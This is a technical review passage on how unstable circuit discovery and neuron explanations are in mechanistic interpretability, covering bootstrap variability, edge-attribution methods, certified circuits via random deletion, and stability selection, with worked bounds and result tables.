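Retrained SAEs are hard to compare because every training run produces new candidate features. Circuit searches don't have this problem because a trained network's components stay the same from one search to the next. A circuit is a subset of those components that supposedly carries out one behavior. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 possible edges, the connections between its input, attention heads, feedforward layers and output. As with genes, a researcher can count how often a method selects each edge.

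### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Each prompt $x$ has a corrupted version $x'$, for instance with different names. The score of edge $e$ is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the signal that the edge carries on prompt $x$ and $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the right name. The score is therefore the change in the output when this edge alone carries the signal from the corrupted prompt. Researchers average the scores over all prompts and build the circuit from the edges that matter most. Exact scores require extra runs of the model for every edge and prompt, so most researchers approximate them from gradients. Two common ways to do this are edge attribution patching (EAP) and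 a refinement called EAP-IG.

An edge's exact score varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 1,000 prompts would still reduce the relative error to about 3 percent, but small errors can change the circuit if many edges score close to the cutoff.

To see how much the circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues compared their edges with the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. They created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average index for indirect object identification (IOI) and for Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a span of years with a later year:

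| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Including a third task, subject-verb agreement, the overall averages were 0.561 for bootstrap samples and 0.790 for new datasets. The average for paraphrases, which excludes the agreement task, was 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches 0.8 under bootstrap resampling. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement reached 0.8, and its circuits were all identical.

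Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new or reworded prompts did. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 percent of the prompts, which makes it less varied, but the experiments probably differed in some other way too. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from new datasets, so resampling alone may not explain the gap between 0.561 and 0.790.

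Changing the method could alter a circuit even more. On Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The circuits shared only 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their predictions differed from the full model's about equally often (on 19 and 20 percent of prompts).

### Templates, measures and other choices

Part of the variation comes from the gradient approximation. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's signal. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays constant, while the gradient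 is 0 in the first half and 4 in the second. The signal contributed nothing, because it changed only while the output was insensitive to it. CEAP gives it a score of 0, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2 and gives it a score of 2. When Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts, the CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits.

They also computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but hardly at all between them. This is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. If a dataset mixes templates that use different circuits, its average circuit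 may not describe any of them well.

The choice of prompts may still matter less than other decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. For 41 percent of circuits, the statement attributed the behavior to many components in early layers, and for 28 percent, the next most common result, to a few components in late layers. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73 percent of the time. Fixing the measure of success lowered this figure by 14 percentage points, while fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points.

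The 4 percent overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 5 percent with one of 200. Among circuits of equal size, 27 percent of pairs disagreed about which layers were responsible, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore found some common structure, but a single circuit is weak evidence about where in the model the computation happens.

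One response is to keep only the edges that many searches select. Méloux and colleagues found 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, using varying data and settings, and counted how often each edge appeared. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and just one, from feedforward layer 10 to the output, appeared in more than 90 percent. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear across settings. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use bootstrap samples to find edges with consistent scores, which helped them build circuits that matched the full model's behavior more closely. Neither approach provides a bound on errors.

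### Deleting examples and counting votes

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a guarantee. Their method works with any procedure that turns a dataset into a circuit, and its components can be edges or neurons:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times.
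4. Compute each component's vote, the share of runs that selected it.
5. Include the component if its vote is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if the vote against it is reliably above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit leaves out components with no decision.

"Reliably" refers to the vote that infinitely many runs would give. Anani and colleagues guess each decision from one batch of runs and test it on another, correcting for the number of components. With 99.9 percent confidence, all the decisions that pass match that vote.

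The guarantee comes from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, who developed it for malware detectors that have to withstand small changes to a file. Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples in the dataset. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, the random deletion removes all the replaced examples, and the remaining data are the same as if nobody had changed anything. Only the other runs can turn out differently. If a component's vote was $\mu$, its vote on the edited dataset is therefore at least

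$$\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$$

The same bound holds for adding or removing examples. A component with a vote above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r$ is at least one half, which gives the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the ratio is 5.67, so the radius is 5. After five edits, the vote is at least $0.95 - 1 + 0.59 = 0.54$. After six, the bound is 0.48, so the majority could change.

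Anani and colleagues say their guarantee keeps the certified circuit itself unchanged, but their proof shows only that the majority vote on each certified edge stays the same. Suppose the discovery method selects an edge on every subset of the original data but drops it whenever one particular new prompt is present. Swapping in that prompt lowers the edge's vote from 1 to 0.9. This is below the threshold of 0.95, so the certification method would abstain and the edge would disappear from the circuit. A single edit can therefore turn a certified inclusion into an abstention, although even five edits cannot turn it into a certified exclusion.

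### Smaller circuits, with some reservations

Anani and colleagues tested the method on the image classifier ResNet-101 with 50 images for each of 100 classes, and on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts per task. To measure accuracy, they switched off everything outside the circuit in ResNet-101 and kept only the circuit's edges active in GPT-2 small. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, followed in brackets by the share of components that circuit used. ImageNet-A contains photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses and surroundings. The standard circuits come from a single run of the same discovery method.

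| Test | Full model | Standard circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| ResNet-101, OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.00 | 1.00 (30%) | 1.00 (13%) |
| GPT-2, harder IOI with distractions | 0.79 | 0.85 (30%) | 0.91 (30%) |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 1.00 | 1.00 (4%) | 1.00 (1%) |

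The image scores are hard to interpret because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100 percent. This may be how a circuit can score 94 percent on ImageNet-A when the full model scores 7 percent. Testing the crocodile circuit on images of other classes would show whether it can still tell crocodiles from anything else.

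The improvement also depended on how the discovery method scored neurons. With two other scoring rules, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two points. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the best accuracies differed by at most about two points on any dataset. Averaging alone does not explain the gains for ResNet-101, since certified circuits were clearly more accurate than circuits made up of all neurons with a vote above one half.

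On text, certified circuits improve on standard ones mainly in size. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ for each test and reported the best one. This selection gave the certified circuits an advantage over the standard ones.

The largest radius, 59 edits, came from setting $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$. With 100 prompts, each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of runs keep none. An edge selected in every non-empty run would get only 63 percent of the vote from those runs, so it can reach 95 percent only if most of the empty runs also count as votes for it. The published algorithm does not specify what happens in an empty run. If the software redraws until at least one prompt remains, the argument above supports a radius of only about 33 for replacements.

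With 50 images per class, large radii lowered accuracy on the vision tests, but with 1,000 images, circuits with a radius of 59 did better than standard ones on every dataset. The extra runs add little computing time for image circuits, because the computer can score each image once and reuse the scores. A thousand runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search.

### Two guarantees from similar votes

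Stability selection also resamples the data and counts votes, but its guarantee is different. The bound from Shah and Samworth limits the expected number of rarely selected components on the final list. If a method picks 10 percent of GPT-2's edges on each half of the prompts and the threshold is 0.95, this expected number is at most 361. The certificate guarantees that a component's majority would survive a few changes to this particular dataset, but it doesn't limit the expected number of rarely selected components.

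The two guarantees also need different assumptions. Shah and Samworth's bound requires independent examples, because it concerns what the selector would do on other samples from the same source. The certificate holds for any dataset, however it was collected, but covers only datasets close to the original. A fresh sample of 100 prompts could differ from the original in all 100, more than even the largest radius covers. A typical bootstrap sample amounts to replacing about 37 prompts, so a radius of 5 doesn't cover most of the resampling that Méloux and colleagues studied.

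One set of runs can't easily provide both guarantees. Stability selection uses half the data at a time, which corresponds roughly to $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$. At that value, a threshold of 0.95 gives a certified radius of zero.

Neither vote can reveal an error that the discovery method makes every time. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same 100 edges would get unanimous votes, so all 100 edges would be certified and would also pass stability selection. A confounder in the dataset can pass both votes in the same way. Anani and colleagues show neurons for hands and wrists that their method dropped from the circuit for "digital watch". The method could drop them because the votes on them were split, which would not happen if every photograph of a watch showed a wrist.

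The certificate also applies only to a fixed discovery method and settings, so it does not cover a change in the measure of success. In Mahale's study, such a change mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

### Resampling the explanation of a neuron

Even when the component is fixed, its description may depend on the examples. Automatic methods explain a neuron in a vision model by comparing its activity on a set of images with a list of concepts and choosing the closest match. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeat this on 100 bootstrap samples of the images. They collect the most frequent answers until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and report that set instead of a single concept.

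The concept assigned to a neuron varied a good deal between runs. With NetDissect, a neuron's most frequent concept was assigned in an average of 79 percent of runs in ResNet-50, 91 percent in ViT-B/16 and only 28 percent in ConvNeXt. It took about two concepts per neuron to cover 90 percent of the runs in ResNet-50 and about seven in ConvNeXt.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds that of every other concept by at least $\Delta$. If similarity means how often the neuron and the concept agree, the probability $p$ that a run picks the wrong concept is at most

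$$2\,|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

for $|C|$ concepts and $n$ independent images. With 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and a lead of 5 percentage points, this is about 0.9 percent. With a lead of 3 points, the formula gives a value above 1 and so no guarantee. Two concepts that each appear in 1 percent of images can differ in agreement by at most 2 points, so this version of the guarantee is of little use for telling rare concepts apart.

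The proof then treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all draw on the same images. If those images happen to favor the wrong concept, most runs will make the same mistake, and adding runs will not help. The set can miss the right concept only if at least 95 runs were wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $100p/95$, even if the runs are strongly related. If $p$ is 0.9 percent, the set would contain the right concept with at least 99 percent probability. But Yan and colleagues derive $p$ for fresh images, and a bootstrap sample contains repeats, so the error rate of each run may be higher.
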